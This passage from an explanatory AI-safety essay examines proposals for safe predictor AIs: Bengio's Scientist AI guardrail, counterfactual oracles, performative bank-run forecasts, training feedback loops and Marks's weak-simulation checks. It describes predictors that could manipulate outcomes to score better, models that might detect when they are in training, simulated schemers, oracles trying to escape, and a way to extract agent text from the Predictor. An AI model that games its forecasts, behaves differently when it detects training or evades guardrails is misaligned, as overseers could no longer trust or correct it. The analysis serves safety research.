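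The size of C is also unknown. If R were 10^(−20) and training multiplied the dangerous share by 10^19, the limit would be 10%. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because nothing in training points towards dangerous Predictors. That is a good reason to doubt that training would favour them, but training changes a random network enormously, and a general tendency could affect thousands of answers at once. The theorem is a few lines of algebra, and nearly all of the safety argument depends on R and C.

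The design also includes a guardrail in which the Predictor estimates the chance of a specified harm if the system answers and if it doesn't, before any answer is released. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work, but also that saying so would create a 30% chance of harm, so the system withholds the answer.

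Answers that are each acceptable could still be dangerous together. The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If each of a thousand answers raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the effects added up, the odds would rise by a factor of about 22,000, turning a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers would have to check or assume that risk doesn't accumulate this way.

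The Scientist AI proposal also assumes that the ideal answers, which come from applying Bayes' rule to a broad prior, are safe to use with the guardrail. A prior that favours causal models with short descriptions, for example, is much like the universal prior. If Christiano's argument about the universal prior is right, even the ideal answers might give too much weight to the hypothesis that a civilisation is faking the data. The theorem wouldn't protect against this error, because it defines danger by the same ideal answers.

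The proposal is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data-labelling process must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it, and they leave tests of the main assumptions to future work. An experiment on LawZero's research page doesn't test Scientist AI, but it is relevant to the worry that a model might behave well only during training. The researchers disturbed the internal activations of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion weights while the models read a particular sentence. The models could easily identify which sentence it was, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use them to detect that it is in training.

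### Does the Predictor still simulate the agent?

A predictor can sometimes answer a question about a more capable agent without working out what the agent would do, just as it is easier to predict that a chess champion will win than to predict the champion's moves. A Predictor with modest capabilities could estimate that a hostile superintelligence with access to a bank's computers would probably end up with the money. It could use this estimate to reject the superintelligence's proposals, even if each one looked harmless.

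A guardrail like this would also reject most good ideas from an untrusted agent. To approve the good ones, the Predictor has to judge them on their merits. It doesn't need to have thought of them itself, since a proof or a plan is often easier to check than to find, but it must understand their consequences well enough to notice a trap. Predicting exactly what the agent will do next doesn't have this advantage, because the Predictor has to find the answer itself. Bengio and colleagues still expect the Predictor to model planning and deception in other agents, but the design is meant to keep those agents' goals from determining its answers.

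Someone could also turn the Predictor's answers back into text. Bengio and colleagues point out that its probabilities are enough to predict the next token, because a user can ask whether a given token comes next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a program could ask which half contains the next token, choose a half at random using the Predictor's probabilities, and then split that half in the same way until one token is left. This would take about 16 questions per token, or 16,000 for a letter of 1,000 tokens. If the questions were about a letter by a malign superintelligence, the program would write the letter as a malign superintelligence would.

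The rule against speaking as an agent therefore limits how people use the Predictor but not what it can represent. The rule still helps, because a user who asks whether a treatment works gets an estimate that weighs the quack's claims against the evidence, whereas a language model might answer as the quack would. But the software around the Predictor has to enforce the rule, and Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't prevent people from using the Predictor as part of an agent.

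### A forecast that causes a bank run

A bank run happens when many depositors try to withdraw their money at once because they expect others to do the same. Suppose a well-known predictor publishes the chance of a run. A forecast below 50% calms people, and the chance becomes 5%. A forecast of 50% or more frightens them, and it becomes 99%. Both 5% and 99% would therefore be accurate forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls such a prediction a fixed point, because it matches what the predictor believes will happen once it has made that prediction.

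The two forecasts have different expected logarithmic losses. If the published forecast is p and the resulting chance of a run is q, the expected loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). This is about 0.20 for the 5% forecast and 0.06 for the 99% forecast. A predictor that chose its forecasts to minimise this loss would publish the 99% forecast and cause the run, because the outcome would then be easier to predict.

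Such a predictor may also get a lower loss by publishing a forecast that differs from its own estimate. Suppose the chance of a run is 10% plus 0.8 times the forecast. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is 50%, with a loss of 0.69. Publishing 5% makes the chance 14%, and publishing 95% makes it 86%. Both forecasts are inaccurate, but each has a loss of only 0.46 because it pushes people towards one extreme.

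*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that rules which normally reward honest forecasts can reward manipulation when forecasts affect outcomes. It also constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in the paper's model. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors. In a simple version, each of two predictors would be scored on its rival's loss minus its own. If both published the same forecast, they would tie whatever the outcome, so neither would gain from making events easier to predict.

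Scientist AI deals with such cases outside the Predictor. The surrounding software checks what would happen if it published each possible forecast and looks for fixed points. In the first bank example, it finds 5% and 99%, then applies an openly stated rule, such as choosing the one with the lower risk of harm. Under that rule, it would publish 5% and probably prevent the run. If there is no fixed point, it can choose the forecast that comes closest to being one.

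Choosing between forecasts by a written rule is much better than leaving the choice to a hidden preference, but it is still a choice about what should happen. In an election, two forecasts might each help a different candidate win. No rule for choosing between them would be neutral, so whoever writes the rule would have real power over the result.

Consequence-invariant training gives only partial protection if the Predictor itself has a preference. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a point moves left or right along a line at each step, and the forecast sets the chance of each direction within limits. If the Predictor treats mirror-image futures alike, it can't steer the point towards 10 from both sides, because it would also have to steer it towards −10. It could still steer the point towards 0, which is its own mirror image. This kind of symmetry seems unlikely to help much when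 a forecast could affect whether a bank run happens, because a bank run isn't the mirror image of an ordinary week.

### Predicting a world where nobody reads the answer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody would read its answer. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and has the goal of escaping.

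The method rewards the oracle only for answers that people never see. After the oracle answers, a random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone, an event called an erasure. An automatic system later compares the hidden answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the operators switch the oracle off without a reward before they read its answer. Because the oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, it can't gain anything by manipulating them. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

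If the chance of a bank run would be 20% without a forecast, the oracle predicts 20%. In the first bank example, publishing this prediction lowers the chance to 5%. The prediction is then wrong, but the oracle had no incentive to favor a run.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the method with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies made profits of 0 to 25. If the prediction was public, a company made 70% of what it would have made otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would make if nobody saw its predictions. But a company that would have made 6 without a public prediction made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The only accurate public prediction for that company would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

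The method needs questions whose answers can be scored automatically, by a system that is safe from manipulation. If people ask whether a medical treatment works, they must be willing to test it even when the answer is erased before anyone reads it. They also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if 1% of answers are erased, 100,000 questions provide 1,000 training examples.

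*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning. This avoids throwing away real answers, but the world model then has to correctly represent a situation that may never occur. Neither version controls who wrote the text the oracle predicts, so an oracle asked for next year's best alignment paper might still predict one by a malign author.

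Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of answers that people believe are safe. The oracle would then find it hard to persuade anyone to release it, but a single "yes" can still start a bank run. They say the worst questions for this design are those where giving an answer makes it come true.

### Predictors that ignore their own influence

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls an oracle consequence-blind if it chooses its prediction without considering that prediction's effects. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, so only one answer is correct and it has no incentive to manipulate anyone. The essay recommends aiming for this property, which would not require anyone to hide answers.

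The oracle still has to assume something about what depositors will read. If it assumes they will see no forecast, it forecasts a 20% chance of a run, like the counterfactual oracle. If it assumes they will see a high forecast, perhaps because last month's was high, it forecasts 99%. That forecast frightens depositors into a run, which makes it accurate, even though the oracle didn't choose to cause the run to improve its score.

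Training may also fail to produce an oracle that ignores its own influence. If past forecasts never affected the outcomes in the data, an oracle that exploits its influence could make exactly the same predictions as one that ignores it. In the discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one commenter objected that arguments for expecting an exploitative oracle start by imagining a clever agent trapped in a box, whereas developers actually fit a model to past observations and extrapolate. Another commenter answered that the model that fits best may well be a planner, because planners are more general than collections of simple rules.

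The objection seems stronger for ordinary training, since a model can contain a planner without having plans of its own. It is weaker if developers repeatedly test models in the real world and keep the ones whose forecasts come true. In the bank example, this would favour models that publish a forecast of 99%, even if no model had planned to cause a run.

### When predictions become training data

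The researcher Jan Kulveit argues that a pure predictor could come to steer the world without any planning. A language model's text affects the world, and some of it ends up on the internet, where developers collect training data for the next model. Suppose a model finds a very good explanation of a formula. Students repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those. If that model can produce the same explanation, training reinforces it. Over time, training would favour ways of computing that make what people write more like the model's own output.

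This loop is slow now because it mostly works through new versions of a model. Kulveit expects it to speed up as models get live access to the internet or learn continuously. He doesn't think the model needs to want anything for this to happen.

The strength of the effect depends on whether anything amplifies what the model writes. Suppose people use a phrase in 10% of their articles, and a model writes some of the new articles in each generation. If the model uses the phrase as often as it appears in its training data, the share stays at 10% however much the model writes. If the model uses the phrase twice as often, the share settles at about 11% when the model writes 10% of the new articles, and at 30% when it writes 40% of them. Amplification could come from software that always picks the most likely word, or from people who copy the outputs they like best.

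Feedback can change the world, but in this example it has no aim. It reinforces whatever spreads, which could be a clear explanation, a catchphrase or a flattering lie. Steering towards a distant goal would require something more, such as a model that planned how its successors would learn. Feedback could still do harm without an aim. If a model forecast a 60% chance of a bank run and the run followed, the next model would learn from a case that seemed to justify alarm.

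Bengio and colleagues keep such effects out of each training run but allow later runs to use observations of what happened after earlier models answered. The loop could therefore continue from one model to the next. Their labels would help because they distinguish a record that an AI forecast the bank run from a record that the bank was in trouble. The next Predictor could then learn that the forecast may have caused the panic. An ordinary language model often cannot determine who wrote a sentence or what the author had been reading.

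### Trying a weaker simulation first

People who want to simulate a capable agent could first simulate a weaker version of it. Luke Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, compares this to choosing a birthday present by imagining how a friend would react. (He is not the Marks who helped develop the persona selection model.) The imagined friend is too crude to be dangerous but may still be a useful guide.

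In his scheme, a user adds a description of acceptable goals to every request and gives both to a weak model that people have good reason to think is harmless. The weak model simulates what would happen, then simulates a judge that decides whether the result fits the description. The strong model receives the request only if the judge approves.

Marks turns to this because he thinks nobody can prove a simulated agent safe by inspecting its design. He adapts an argument by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff about an agent that builds a successor. Suppose the successor acts only after proving that the action serves the builder's goal. To trust it in general, the builder has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same system of logic, this is impossible unless the system contradicts itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove "if I can prove that 1 = 2, then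 1 = 2" could also prove that 1 = 2.

This rules out only one kind of safety proof. A builder with a stronger system of logic can show that a weaker one is reliable. People can also prove particular facts about a program without trusting all its reasoning, for example that a calculator has no instructions for sending email. A simulated swindler is also unlikely to act only on formal proofs. He is very hard to inspect for more ordinary reasons, such as the size of the network and the difficulty of defining safe behaviour. So Marks's conclusion is too strong, although he is probably right that developers won't have a complete proof.

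Marks admits that his scheme could fail in two ways. The weak model might represent the stronger agent badly, or the agent's behaviour might change suddenly once the simulation is powerful enough. For example, a simulated schemer might cooperate only because the weak model can't generate a plan to betray anyone, and the judge has the same limits.

Rare failures would be hard to find even if both models behaved identically. If 1,000 trial runs finish without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A million runs at that rate would include about 3,000 failures.

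The scheme would still catch requests that go wrong in obvious ways, and it needs little compute compared with running the strong model. The scheme would be more convincing if developers used a series of models, each only slightly stronger than the last, and checked how well each one predicted the behaviour of the next. Marks himself says that informal guarantees shouldn't reassure anyone about to release a superintelligent agent.
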